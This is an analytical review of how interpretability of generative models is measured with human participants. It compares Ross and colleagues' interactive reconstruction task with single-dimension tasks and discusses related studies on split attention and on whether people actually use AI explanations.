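Split attention is the effort of combining two sources of information that make sense only together. Sweller's example is a geometry diagram with the solution written underneath. The reader has to look back and forth to work out which angle each line of the solution refers to, which takes up memory that could have been used to learn geometry. Writing each step inside the diagram removes the need to look back and forth.

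Chandler and Sweller (1992), in *The Split-Attention Effect as a Factor in the Design of Instruction*, tested this with trainees learning a programming language for machine tools. Trainees whose text and diagrams were physically integrated did better than those given the usual separate layout. In their other experiment, students read research reports in which related passages were either integrated or left in their usual separate places. The integrated group spent less time reading and scored higher.

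Later results are mostly consistent with this. Cenkci and Schroeder (2018), in *Spatial Contiguity and Spatial Split-Attention Effects in Multimedia Learning Environments*, pooled 58 comparisons with 2,426 participants. Integrated designs had an advantage of 0.63 standard deviations, fairly large for a change of layout. *Realistic details impact learners independently of split-attention effects* (2023) reports an experiment in which people remembered less and rated the mental load as higher when labels were separated.

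Some experiments have found no split-attention effect. Zhang, de Koning and Paas (2024), in *Does presentation size of instructional materials influence the split-attention effect?*, had 146 students learn about the kidney from text and a picture, which were integrated or separate and large or small. Neither layout nor size affected retention, comprehension or rated load. They list several other recent failures to replicate the effect, and note that most studies that measured mental load could not confirm the usual explanation for the effect. The effect tends to appear when the material is complex, neither source makes sense alone and the learners are beginners. At least the first and last of these conditions hold for participants facing an unfamiliar five-dimensional model.

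This research supports putting related things close together, but that is only half of Ross and colleagues' argument. They also worry that people will ignore a separate visualisation because guessing is quicker. The learning experiments do not test this problem of motivation, and their findings about split attention do not apply to someone who never looks at the examples.

Interactive reconstruction guarantees that people use the display, since there is no other way to reach an answer. But it only partly reduces split attention, because participants still have to watch the sliders, the current output, the target and the agreement percentage. The interface can overlay the output and target images, but Ross and colleagues turned the overlay off by default for MNIST because pilot users preferred to see the digits side by side.

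### Continuous feedback

Ross and colleagues cite *The Design of Everyday Things*, by the human-centred design researcher Don Norman, on the value of feedback. People learn whether they were right only after answering in the single-dimension task, but in interactive reconstruction they see the effect of every movement immediately. A participant can raise z₁, see the curve tilt, and so test a guess about z₁ in under a second before trying another.

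Norman's principle is general design advice and does not establish that moving sliders helps people understand a machine-learning model. Experiments on interactive explanations have had mixed results. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* that many of these experiments gave the interactive group more information than the static group, so any benefit could have come from the extra information.

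They removed this difference in a study of 64 people without expert knowledge. Everyone saw examples of how an input would have to change for a classifier to give a different answer, and could ask for new ones. One group had fixed settings, one had settings that a program varied at random, and one adjusted the settings themselves. The groups did not differ in measured understanding. People who controlled the settings reported the most mental demand and frustration, and people with fixed settings rated their own understanding highest.

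This is evidence against control being valuable in itself. It is weaker evidence against interactive reconstruction, where participants get information about the model by moving the sliders. All three groups could also keep asking for new examples, so the experiment did not compare immediate and delayed feedback.

Feedback also helps only if it is informative. In the worked example, when the participant corrects the slope, the picture improves but the percentage falls to zero, so the participant gets conflicting feedback on a correct change.

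### When the distance disagrees with the eye

Choosing a distance is harder for images than for curves. Ross and colleagues leave out the background that the two images share. For dSprites, they add up the differences in brightness and divide by the total brightness of both images. Counting matching pixels would not work, because most of each dSprites image is black. Two 64 × 64 images, each with a white figure of 200 pixels, could have their figures in opposite corners and still match on 90.2% of pixels, which would be enough to pass. Under the brightness measure, their agreement would be 0%.

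They first tried the same formula on MNIST, but it behaved confusingly in pilots with heavily regularised models such as the β-TCVAE, which often draw strokes with soft grey edges. They changed the display to pure black and white and used a stricter formula:

agreement = (pixels white in both images) / (pixels white in either image)

Participants had to reach a 75% match. To find this threshold, the researchers asked pilot users to match digits without a target percentage and to say when they felt "far away" or "close enough".

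Even so, eight of the ten students in the MNIST think-aloud study said the percentage did not match their own sense of similarity. For example, if a vertical stroke is three pixels wide and the target stroke is one pixel to the right, they share two of the four columns they cover, so the formula gives only 50% agreement, although most people would call the images nearly identical. Participants rarely reached the threshold without feeling that the images were similar, but they were frustrated that early changes in the percentage seemed unrelated to their progress.

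A poor distance measure can therefore make a model look harder to understand than it is. It may also affect some models more than others, as the grey edges did, and so change their ranking. Researchers can recalculate errors from the log with a different formula, but they can't tell what participants would have done if the screen had shown a different number. Ross and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each target, or using measures designed to imitate human judgements of similarity if they run fast enough in a browser.

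The software also creates practical problems. The model has to respond immediately, so Ross and colleagues converted their networks to run in the participant's browser. Some of the networks were fairly large, but only two of several hundred users reported trouble running them. Some MNIST participants never used the buttons for discrete dimensions, apparently because the practice questions hadn't included any. Their low scores reflected this gap in the instructions as well as any difficulty with the model.

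Researchers also need to display instances so that people can see small changes and compare each instance with a target. This is easy with images and curves but harder with paragraphs of text or medical records. With audio, participants would have to replay the whole clip after each slider movement. The task also doesn't cover embeddings, and it becomes unwieldy with dozens of sliders.

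## Which task tells interpretable models from uninterpretable ones?

Ross and colleagues compared interactive reconstruction with the single-dimension task by running both on the same models. They expected the ground-truth model, whose latent dimensions are the true factors, to be more interpretable than the plain autoencoder, which mixes those factors. They expected a VAE to fall in between. If a task measures interpretability, people should do clearly better with the ground-truth model than with the autoencoder.

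On Sinelines, the ground-truth model is the formula itself. On dSprites, Ross and colleagues trained a network to draw each image from its true shape, size, rotation and position. These 2021 models were small. The dSprites networks had seven layers and drew black-and-white images of 64 × 64 pixels. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) attaches sliders with readable names to FLUX, a large generator of realistic images. But nobody knows the true factors behind FLUX's pictures, so it would not have suited the comparison, which needed models for which the researchers could say in advance what the right result was.

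### The design

There were six conditions, three for each of the two datasets: reconstruction, single-dimension with exemplars, and single-dimension with traversals. Fifteen Mechanical Turk workers took part in each condition, 90 in all. Every worker used all three models in random order, so an unusually patient worker could not favour one model over another. Workers answered five reconstruction questions or ten single-dimension questions per model.

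Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests across all their experiments, including later ones on handwritten digits. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models were equal. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 22 of the 435 tests would look significant by chance alone. They therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests and lowered the threshold to about 0.00011.

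This threshold is hard to pass with 15 people, because the average difference between two models has to be about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the individual differences. A result that passes is very unlikely to be luck, but a study this small may fail to confirm a real difference.

### Reconstruction put the models in the expected order

The table gives the average results for reconstruction. The last column compares the autoencoder with the ground-truth model.

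| Measure | Dataset | Autoencoder | VAE | Ground truth | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | dSprites | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.0000006 |
| | Sinelines | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.00002 |
| Difficulty (1 to 7) | dSprites | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 0.00002 |
| | Sinelines | 5.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.0007 |
| Error AUC (thousands) | dSprites | 55.8 | 60.1 | 23.6 | 0.0003 |
| | Sinelines | 163.5 | 59.6 | 52.0 | 0.0007 |
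| Slide distance (slider widths) | dSprites | 13.6 | 12.8 | 6.2 | 0.01 |
| | Sinelines | 7.5 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| Response time (seconds) | dSprites | 81 | 97 | 49 | 0.006 |
| | Sinelines | 99 | 53 | 70 | 0.1 |

Only completion rate differed significantly between the ground-truth model and the autoencoder on both datasets after correction. On dSprites, people solved three quarters of the questions with the ground-truth model and fewer than one in six with the autoencoder. Difficulty ratings differed significantly on dSprites only. Error AUC was two to three times as high for the autoencoder, but the difference just missed the corrected significance threshold. Error AUC did differ significantly on both datasets in tests comparing all three models at once.

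Response time and slide distance did not reliably distinguish interpretable models from uninterpretable ones. On Sinelines, people were faster and moved the sliders less with the VAE than with the true formula, though they solved fewer questions. Some of the short times probably came from people skipping questions.

The VAE's results also show that a disentanglement score can be a poor guide to difficulty. On both datasets, its DCI score was 0.40 and its completion rate fell between those of the other two models. But people rated it almost as hard as the autoencoder on dSprites and almost as easy as the formula on Sinelines.

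Remarks from a small think-aloud pilot suggest a reason. On Sinelines, a participant quickly found one dial for slope and another for vertical position, and struggled only with the "squiggliness". On dSprites, a participant found a dial for size, but two other dials moved the figure diagonally, along curved paths. Both VAEs partly separated the factors. The Sinelines VAE separated slope from intercept, which people could use independently, while the dSprites VAE left horizontal and vertical position mixed.

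### The single-dimension task did not

No difference between models in the single-dimension task passed the corrected threshold, on any measure, dataset or visualisation.

| Measure | Dataset | Autoencoder | VAE | Ground truth | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, exemplars | dSprites | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| | Sinelines | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.003 |
| Correct answers, traversals | dSprites | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
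| Difficulty (1 to 7), exemplars | dSprites | 5.3 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 0.03 |
| | Sinelines | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 0.003 |
| "The dial makes sense" (1 to 5), exemplars | dSprites | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| | Sinelines | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

On dSprites with exemplars, people did better with the ground-truth model, as expected, answering 75% of questions correctly compared with 61% with the autoencoder. The difference would have been significant if this had been the only test, but it was much weaker than the difference in reconstruction. The t-statistic, which divides an average difference by its uncertainty so that results on different scales can be compared, was about 3 here and 8.5 for reconstruction.

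On Sinelines with exemplars, the order reversed. People got 81% right with the autoencoder and 65% with the formula, or 72% and 48% after the standard correction for guessing. They also rated the autoencoder easier, as they did with traversals, where the ratings were 3.7 out of 7 for the autoencoder and 5.0 for the formula.

The Sinelines result does not meet the corrected significance threshold, so it does not prove that people do better with the autoencoder. But a researcher with only this task and dataset would have had some reason to prefer the autoencoder and none to prefer the formula. The researcher could not have used ratings to correct this mistake, because workers agreed equally often that each model's dials made sense.

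Ten questions per model also give only a rough measure. If a person has a 65% chance of getting each question right, their score will have a standard deviation of about 0.15 through luck alone. The observed spread between people in the exemplar versions was 0.11 to 0.18, so the task could hardly distinguish between participants. Averaging over 15 people removes much of this noise but not a bias that affects everyone.

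### Why the autoencoder came out ahead

Ross and colleagues trace the reversal to features of the questions that made the autoencoder's easier and the formula's harder.

The autoencoder's exemplars were often so uniform that they were easy to match by eye. For some dimensions, the curves in the high group closely resembled one another, as did the curves in the low group. The program makes exemplars by setting one dimension to an extreme value and leaving the others unchanged. In a model with mixed dimensions, one extreme value may dominate the whole curve, which would explain the uniformity.

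The formula, by contrast, has dimensions that are simple to describe but hard to read from a finished curve, such as phase, whose low and high bands look alike. Rotation on dSprites poses the same problem. Accuracy on phase and rotation was close to the one third expected from guessing, while accuracy on slope, shape and size approached 100%.

Phase cannot explain the whole reversal. If people got a third of the phase questions right, their average on the other four dimensions was about 73%, still below the autoencoder's 81%. Amplitude and frequency explain some of the rest, because each can hide the other. For example, a wave with a large amplitude of 3.5, a very low frequency of 0.03 and a phase of 0 looks like a straight line over the range used in the earlier worked example, t from 0 to 6.3, where 3.5 sin(0.03t) is almost exactly 0.105t. The participant sees a line slightly steeper than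 a lower amplitude would produce and has no way to tell that the amplitude is high.

Frequency is hard to judge when the wave is nearly flat. Amplitudes in Sinelines follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so about 22% of curves have an amplitude below 0.25. Even someone who knows the formula may have to guess the frequency of such a curve.

These difficulties arise because participants must give the value of one particular dimension. In reconstruction, any setting that produces the right curve counts as correct, so a participant can pass by using a little extra slope in place of a slow wave. So on Sinelines, the single-dimension task penalised the formula for ambiguities that did not affect reconstruction.

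The choice of picture also affected the scores. In the dSprites traversals, people answered questions about vertical position almost perfectly but struggled with horizontal position. Each traversal runs from left to right, so a figure's sideways movement is easy to confuse with the change of position from one image to the next. With exemplars, the two kinds of position were about equally hard. Both versions used the same model, so the gap with traversals came from the page layout.

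### What three people said while doing the tasks

Before the crowd study, Ross and colleagues ran the think-aloud pilot with three graduate students. Each student did two of the six combinations of task and dataset, so each combination had one participant.

None of the remarks about the single-dimension task describe a growing understanding of the model. One student first formed hypotheses about what the dimensions meant, then found them "irrelevant" for making decisions. Another matched the pictures directly, and a third remark described the strategy as "blind trust" in visual matching. The student who tried both visualisations found exemplars easier because they were already sorted into low, medium and high, whereas with a traversal the viewer had to imagine the boundaries between those categories.

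In the reconstruction task, the same students talked about the dimensions themselves. One student named all five dimensions of the ground-truth model on the first dSprites question: shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. The same student could not tell what the autoencoder's dimensions did. On Sinelines, another student found the formula much easier to work out than the autoencoder.

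The pilot helps explain the crowd results by showing how someone could do well on single-dimension questions about a model they didn't understand. But it can't show how common this was among the 60 crowd workers who did that task. The students were also thinking aloud, which may have changed how hard they tried.

### Handwritten digits

MNIST has no ground-truth model, so Ross and colleagues used it to compare training methods rather than tasks. They ran only the interactive reconstruction task. Each of 105 crowd workers used one model and answered seven questions, with 15 workers per model.

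Besides the autoencoder, the VAE and the β-TCVAE, the researchers tested two models that treat the digit's identity separately. InfoGAN is a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. It also learns, without labels, to keep some of its latent numbers recoverable from the image, which partly separates the digit's identity from its style. The semi-supervised model is a β-TCVAE that received the correct digit labels during training. An extra row of buttons selects the digit, and the continuous sliders control style. They expected this model to be the most interpretable.

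| Model | Continuous dimensions | Completion rate | Difficulty (1 to 7) | Error AUC (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.38 | 5.6 | 15.7 |
| VAE | 5 | 0.40 | 5.9 | 18.6 |
| InfoGAN | 5 in total | 0.51 | 5.7 | 21.3 |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 0.62 | 5.0 | 16.0 |
| Semi-supervised | 5 | 0.73 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 0.35 | 5.3 | 47.8 |
| Semi-supervised | 10 | 0.71 | 4.4 | 7.6 |

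The semi-supervised model was best on every measure. Its advantage over the five-dimensional autoencoder was significant at the corrected threshold for error AUC but not for completion rate (p = 0.0006) or difficulty (p = 0.001). These comparisons had less statistical power than the earlier ones because different people used different models.

The ranking below first place depends on the measure. By completion rate, the β-TCVAE was second, InfoGAN third, and the VAE and autoencoder almost tied for last. By average error AUC, the autoencoder was second and InfoGAN last. A few people with very high errors account for part of this difference. The median error AUC was 10.5 for the β-TCVAE and 14.5 for the autoencoder, which puts the two in the same order as their completion rates.

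Ross and colleagues conclude that methods which improve disentanglement on synthetic data also improve interpretability on real data. The crowd results firmly support this for the semi-supervised model, which was trained with labels. The evidence for the β-TCVAE is suggestive: its completion rate was higher than the autoencoder's, but no difference was large enough to pass the threshold. The results for the plain VAE don't support the conclusion, despite its reputation for tidier representations. It partly solved the problem of mixed dimensions on Sinelines, but people did no better with it than with the autoencoder on MNIST.

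### The names people gave to dimensions

Ten students did the same task while thinking aloud, each using the autoencoder, the β-TCVAE and the semi-supervised model. Five used versions with five dimensions, and the other five used versions with ten. Ross and colleagues encouraged the students to type a name beside each control when they thought they knew what it did.

These names give some evidence about understanding, independently of the reconstruction score. If several people separately give a dimension the same name, they have probably noticed a real, visible effect.

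Students gave four of the five-dimensional autoencoder's dimensions one name each, including "791" and "stretch", and gave the fifth none. They gave every control of the semi-supervised model at least four names. All the names for the row of buttons meant the digit, and the names for one of the sliders included "Rotation", "rotate" and "ccw", short for counterclockwise. One student called another slider "thickness", while others called it "width".

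Names for the β-TCVAE's dimensions were less consistent, and several described changes from one digit to another. Two students called the same dimension "3-5-6" and "3-5-blob", and two called another "6-7" and "7-6?". Ross and colleagues rightly count these pairs as consistent, but the dimensions still mix a digit's identity with its shape. Agreement between names therefore shows that people can recognise what a dimension does, even when it is entangled, but not that the dimension controls only one thing.

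The students' opinions were clearer than the crowd's scores. All ten found the semi-supervised model more comprehensible than the autoencoder. Eight put the β-TCVAE above the autoencoder, and nine put it below the semi-supervised model. No student claimed to understand any model completely. One student found some of the semi-supervised model's dials easy to understand and others "more obscure".

The same researchers ran the sessions and judged which names matched, and they expected the semi-supervised model to do best. The names of the digit buttons are unsurprising, since the researchers had supplied digit labels during training. The agreement on rotation is more informative, because the training included no rotation labels.

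### From five dimensions to ten

Doubling the number of dimensions hurt the autoencoder more than the semi-supervised model. The autoencoder's median completion rate fell from three of seven questions to one, the lowest possible because the study kept only people who solved at least one. Its error AUC tripled. The semi-supervised model's average completion rate barely changed, and its median rose from five questions to six.

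Interpretable models may appear to cope better with extra dimensions only because some of those dimensions are barely used. Students gave four of the semi-supervised model's ten continuous dimensions names such as "nothing", "no" or "ignore". The penalty on dependence between dimensions had left these sliders with little effect, so people had only about six sliders to learn, plus the digit buttons.

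The models' reconstruction errors support the same conclusion. When the autoencoder went from five to ten dimensions, its mean squared error on unfamiliar digits fell from 15.5 to 7.2, so it was storing more detail in the new dimensions. The semi-supervised model's error fell only from 20.8 to 20.7, so its extra dimensions added almost nothing to what it could draw or to what people had to understand.

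Extra sliders hinder users more consistently in experiments where every slider matters. In Dang and colleagues' study of StyleGAN2, the sliders always controlled the directions in which faces vary most. They estimate that each extra slider raised the number of separate slider movements by 19% and the number of switches between sliders by 27%, and cut the odds of a participant reporting success by about 30%. They recommend showing at most three to five sliders in products for the public.

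The students also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether they understood what many of the dimensions meant. Ratings averaged 3.6 for the five-dimensional semi-supervised model and 2.4 for the ten-dimensional one, yet crowd workers' completion rates hardly differed between the two. The students may have rated the ten-dimensional model lower because they counted its idle sliders as dimensions they hadn't understood. Or people may still be able to match targets when they understand individual dimensions less well. Each group had only five students, too few to tell which explanation is right.

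### What made the difference between the tasks?

On dSprites and Sinelines, the reconstruction task distinguished between the models, but the single-dimension task did not. Ross and colleagues deliberately left all four of reconstruction's design features out of the single-dimension task, including building the visualisation into the answer. Any of the four, or some combination, could have produced the result.

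The tasks also differ in ways that were not part of this plan.

| | Single-dimension task | Interactive reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Form of answer | Choose one of three options | Set every control |
| Success by blind guessing | One in three | Unknown, probably low |
| What counts as correct | The value of one hidden dimension | Any setting that gives a close match |
| Questions per model | 10 | 5 |
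| Average time per question | 12 to 19 seconds | 49 to 99 seconds |

Guessing alone scores one third on the single-dimension task, so differences in understanding can show up in only the remaining two thirds of the range. Correcting for guessing widens the gap between the models on dSprites from 14 percentage points to 21, still far short of the 60-point gap in completion rate. The chance level therefore explains only a little of the difference between the two gaps, and it cannot explain why the order of the models reversed on Sinelines.

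Time may have mattered more. People spent roughly twice as long with each model on the reconstruction task, even though it had half as many questions. They may have learned more about the ground-truth model because they had longer to look at it. Someone who spent six minutes with a page of exemplars might also learn more than someone who spent two or three.

The single-dimension task also tests a different ability from reconstruction, because people have to recognise a value rather than combine several dimensions. An entangled model makes dimensions harder to combine by definition, but a single dimension's value may still be easy to recognise, as with u₁ in the mixed version of Sinelines. Reconstruction may therefore separate the models partly because it tests combinations, and a pencil-and-paper test about combinations of dimensions might separate them too.

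The single-dimension task's failure also looks partly fixable. A researcher could leave out phase and rotation, avoid asking about the frequency of flat waves, and check that the exemplars in each group are varied, all without moving the visualisation any closer to the answer. If these changes were enough to rank the ground-truth model first, the original problem would have been badly chosen questions.

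The direct evidence on integration still comes from research on split attention, mostly in teaching. *Evidence-based teaching* adds that the benefit does not hold for learners who already know the material well. We cannot use teaching experiments to measure how much of the gap between these two tasks integration explains. That would require versions of the tasks that differ in only one respect, such as a multiple-choice question with working sliders beside it.

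Later reconstruction studies compare interfaces rather than models or tasks, so they do not fill this gap. Dang and colleagues kept StyleGAN2 fixed and changed the sliders. In 2026, Li and colleagues had 15 students rebuild the same six StyleGAN2 pictures of wild animals twice, once with GANSlider and once with their own interface. These studies show that the task can run on larger models than those of 2021, and that the interface affects the measurements. In Dang and colleagues' study, adding preview images to the sliders reduced the number of movements by an estimated 17%. Researchers who compare models by how much people move the sliders therefore need to keep the interface the same.

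### Two ways to validate a measure

The comparison reflects a disagreement about what would show that a task measures interpretability. Ross and colleagues liken testing a task to testing a set of scales with a known weight. They take one model that is interpretable by construction and one that is not, and ask which task detects the difference. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), a paper on text-based measures of social concepts, calls this kind of evidence known-groups validity.

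Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, instead judge a simplified task by whether its results predict how well people do on the real job, which measurement researchers call criterion-related validity. In their experiments on AI advice about food, results from a simulation task did not predict results from the decision task. Elena Glassman is an author of both papers, so the disagreement is not between two separate groups of researchers.

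Ross and colleagues give two reasons for not adopting the second standard. First, doing a job well doesn't reliably show understanding, because a person can follow good advice without knowing where it came from. Second, researchers rarely have access to the real job, so they substitute another laboratory task and learn only "whether one proxy predicts another".

The second reason is a good one, but it applies more to some tasks than to others. Deciding for oneself whether a meal is fatty is closer to how people use AI advice than predicting what a program will say about the meal, so it can be a better stand-in for real use even though it is imperfect.

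Known-groups evidence depends on someone correctly deciding which models belong in which group. Disentanglement scores support the ranking of the three synthetic models, but Joshi and colleagues show that such scores can mislead. In one of their tests, the disentanglement part of DCI stayed perfect even when an encoder had lost nine of ten factors. This hardly matters for the ground-truth models, because the researchers built them from the true factors, so their classification does not depend on a score.

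It is less certain that disentangled models are interpretable. The Sinelines formula is perfectly disentangled, yet its phase and frequency are hard to see in many curves. People did worse with the formula than with the autoencoder in the single-dimension task, and Ross and colleagues concluded that the task was at fault. But if disentangled models are not always interpretable, the autoencoder may really have been easier for recognising dimensions from static pictures. Participants who were thinking aloud said they did not understand the autoencoder, which supports Ross and colleagues, but the think-aloud remarks on the synthetic models come from only three people.

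Separating extreme cases is also easy, and a task that does it may be useless for detecting smaller differences. On MNIST, where the methods differed less, reconstruction clearly distinguished the semi-supervised model but left the order of the other four uncertain. Researchers choosing between two plausible training methods are usually looking for smaller differences like these.

*The Proxy Presumption* treats known-groups checks as optional and criterion-related checks as a complement. It gives more weight to evidence that a score is not merely a proxy for something else, which in its field means the topic or style of a text. For reconstruction, this would be evidence that completion rates do not simply reflect patience, skill with sliders or the number of sliders that have an effect. The study of synthetic models controlled for patience and skill by using the same people for every model.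 The MNIST crowd study used different people for each model, so it had only random variation to rely on.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses forward simulation to study explanations of a classifier. It treats helping people predict the model under controlled conditions as a minimum requirement for an explanation, but accepts that one that meets this requirement may not help when people and AI work together.

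The right standard for a generative model depends on what people want to do with it. Using sliders to adjust a picture towards an idea is close to reconstruction, so a good completion rate is fairly direct evidence that a model is useful for this. Ross and colleagues instead had in mind scientists and doctors learning something new from the dimensions a model finds in unlabelled data, but they did not test whether people who reconstruct well are better at making such discoveries.

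## Do people ignore a visualisation when they can answer without it?

Ross and colleagues made the visualisation part of how people answer, partly because they expected people to skip a separate one and guess. If people do this, a simulation task can't measure what they learn from the visualisation.

"Ignoring" a visualisation can mean several things. A participant in the single-dimension task might never look at the exemplars, might look at them carefully but misread them and answer wrongly, or might be able to answer from the question alone, in which case looking would add nothing.

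Researchers need different evidence to tell whether people looked at a visualisation, used it or needed it. They can use eye tracking or click logs to tell whether people looked. To tell whether people used what they saw, researchers have to check whether the answers change when the content of the visualisation changes. Telling whether people needed it requires knowing how well they could do without it. Most studies collect only some of this evidence.

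### Predicting an AI's verdict on a plate of food

Ross and colleagues support their argument by citing the food experiments of Buçinca and colleagues. In one of these, 183 Mechanical Turk workers looked at pictures of 24 meals and predicted whether a simulated AI would decide that fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate.

Each picture came with an explanation. For half of the pictures, this was four other meals that the AI classed as similar, and for the other half, it was a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. The AI was wrong about six of the 24 meals. For one of these, the AI listed avocados and bacon when the plate held apples and beets, so an attentive participant could predict that it would overestimate the fat.

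The workers also saw the true fat content of every meal. Buçinca and colleagues included it because they were testing whether people could predict the AI, not whether they knew about nutrition. But this let workers answer without looking at the explanation, by assuming that the AI was always right and comparing the true fat content with the threshold.

| Way of answering | 18 meals the AI got right | 6 meals the AI got wrong | All 24 |
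|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the AI is always right | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Guess | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Predict perfectly from the explanation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average participant | about 72% | about 40% | 64% |

Buçinca and colleagues report the 64% and 40% averages, and the other figures follow from them and the study's design. The shortcut gives a score of 75%, so a participant who never looked at an explanation could have beaten the average participant by 11 percentage points.

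If people had used only the three methods in the table, the averages would mean that about 31% of answers came from the shortcut, 56% from guessing and 13% from the explanations. But participants had other methods, such as judging the meal by eye, and someone who read an explanation carefully but drew the wrong conclusion would be counted as guessing. The scores therefore can't show how many people looked at the explanations.

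### Does a prediction task force people to look?

Buçinca and colleagues hold almost the opposite view to the one Ross and colleagues cite them for. They argue that prediction tasks force people to pay attention to explanations, and suggest that participants "cannot complete the task without engaging analytically with the explanations". Their own design contradicts this, because participants could answer every question without that kind of engagement.

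The results don't show that people skipped the explanations either. If everyone had taken the shortcut, nobody would have predicted any of the AI's mistakes, but people predicted two in five. That is slightly fewer than they would have predicted by tossing a coin, so it isn't good evidence that they read carefully. The experiment also had no group that made predictions without an explanation, and the researchers did not record where people looked.

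The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different comparisons. Buçinca and colleagues compare predicting an AI's decision with making one's own. Ross and colleagues compare a separate display with one that people have to operate. People may well pay more attention to an explanation when predicting an AI's decision than when making their own, and still be free to ignore it.

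### Deciding for oneself with the AI's help

In a second experiment, 102 other workers decided for themselves whether the same meals exceeded the threshold, this time without seeing the true fat content. The 18 who had no AI got 46% right, the 19 who saw only the AI's recommendation got 68%, and the 65 who saw recommendations with both kinds of explanation got 74%. Accepting every recommendation would have scored 75%, so people could again have matched the 74% average without reading any explanations.

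The answers to individual questions are better evidence than overall accuracy that people used the explanations. When the AI was wrong, people still answered correctly 63% of the time with the example meals, but only 48% of the time with the ingredient list. The same people saw both kinds of explanation, so differences between participants can't account for the gap. At least some of them must have looked at the explanations and changed their answers because of them. However, the gap doesn't show whether either kind of explanation helped people catch more errors than they would have with no explanation.

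Preferences reversed between the two experiments. Among participants who predicted the AI's decisions, 62% preferred the version with example meals and 58% trusted it more. Among those who made their own decisions, 63% preferred the version with ingredient lists and 65% trusted it more, even though it made them worse at catching the AI's errors.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect mental effort explains the reversal. People predicting the AI's decisions rated the ingredient lists as more demanding. The researchers think these people preferred the easier kind of explanation because they had to work through the explanations to do the task. People making their own decisions could avoid that work by accepting the AI's recommendation, and may have taken a demanding explanation as a sign that the AI was competent.

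This account is plausible but untested, since the researchers measured neither gaze nor reading time. A simpler possibility is that the ingredient lists were more relevant to one of the tasks. Knowing that a dish contains cream cheese helps someone decide whether it is fatty, but is less useful to someone who already knows its fat content. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so the reversal is probably real.

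### How thinking aloud changes the result

Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the example meals, and ten found the examples easier to understand. Although these participants were making their own decisions, their preferences resembled those of the people who had been predicting the AI's decisions.

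The researchers suggest that talking about the explanations made the students examine them more closely. Thinking aloud would then be a form of cognitive forcing, which gets people to reason about a decision instead of going with their first impression. A more familiar form is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people made their best decisions when they answered first.

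The students' preferences are unlikely to be due to chance. If each student had a 37% chance of preferring the examples, as in the crowd experiment, the probability of at least eight of the 11 preferring them would be about 2%. But the students also differed from the crowd workers in education and sat in a room with a researcher, and the study can't separate these influences from the effect of talking.

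If thinking aloud does increase engagement, the students in the small studies by Ross and colleagues probably paid more attention to the displays than the crowd workers did. The students' remarks would then be a poor guide to how often crowd workers looked at the displays. Thinking aloud did not guarantee careful study, though, since one student still matched pictures by eye.

### Data scientists who trusted the charts

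Ross and colleagues also cite *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) for the difference between think-aloud studies and ordinary use. In that study, Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, along with charts of how much each input contributed to its predictions. The researchers had planted several problems in the data. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age.

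The 11 participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems the researchers were looking for, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at 38, could not explain it, and concluded that it made sense. Only two participants underused the tools, because the explanations lacked the content or clarity they expected.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with rearranged labels that made the least important inputs look the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had taken in some of the content. But they were no more likely than the others to voice suspicions about the data or the tools, and they rated the model just as ready for use. For each type of chart, fewer than 6% of participants could accurately describe what the score axis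 measured.

The main problem in this study was that people looked at the charts and trusted them too much. Kaur and colleagues also did not compare people who thought aloud with people who worked silently. The paper therefore gives little support to the claim that people engage with a visualisation when they think aloud and skip it in practice.

### Less time and more wrong answers

A later experiment did measure time. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 machine-learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about the same kind of income model. One group had no interpretability tools and had to find or write code for any charts they wanted. Two groups had ready-made charts, and two had interactive tools for exploring the data and the model.

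| | No tools | Ready-made charts | Interactive tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 19.7 | 3.9 and 4.6 | 3.3 and 4.6 |
| Correct answers | 59% | 44% and 42% | 41% and 42% |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 3.3 and 3.5 | 4.5 and 4.7 |

The difference in time exaggerates any difference in care, because finding and writing code takes time. The difference in accuracy is better evidence of care. Each question had five options, and the researchers counted two as correct, so random choice would score 40%. They don't report this baseline, but people with tools scored barely above it.

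Participants still chose the plainly wrong option less often than chance would predict, and many of their errors came from looking at the charts and choosing the answer that seemed most obvious. Other participants relied on what they already knew about income. One user of an interactive tool wrote, "Even without looking at feature importance, I could make guesses".

Kaur and colleagues explain both habits with Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people accept an answer that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. A clear chart can encourage this by quickly giving people a plausible answer. In an exploratory analysis, people who found their setup easier to use put less effort into the task and asked for fewer hints.

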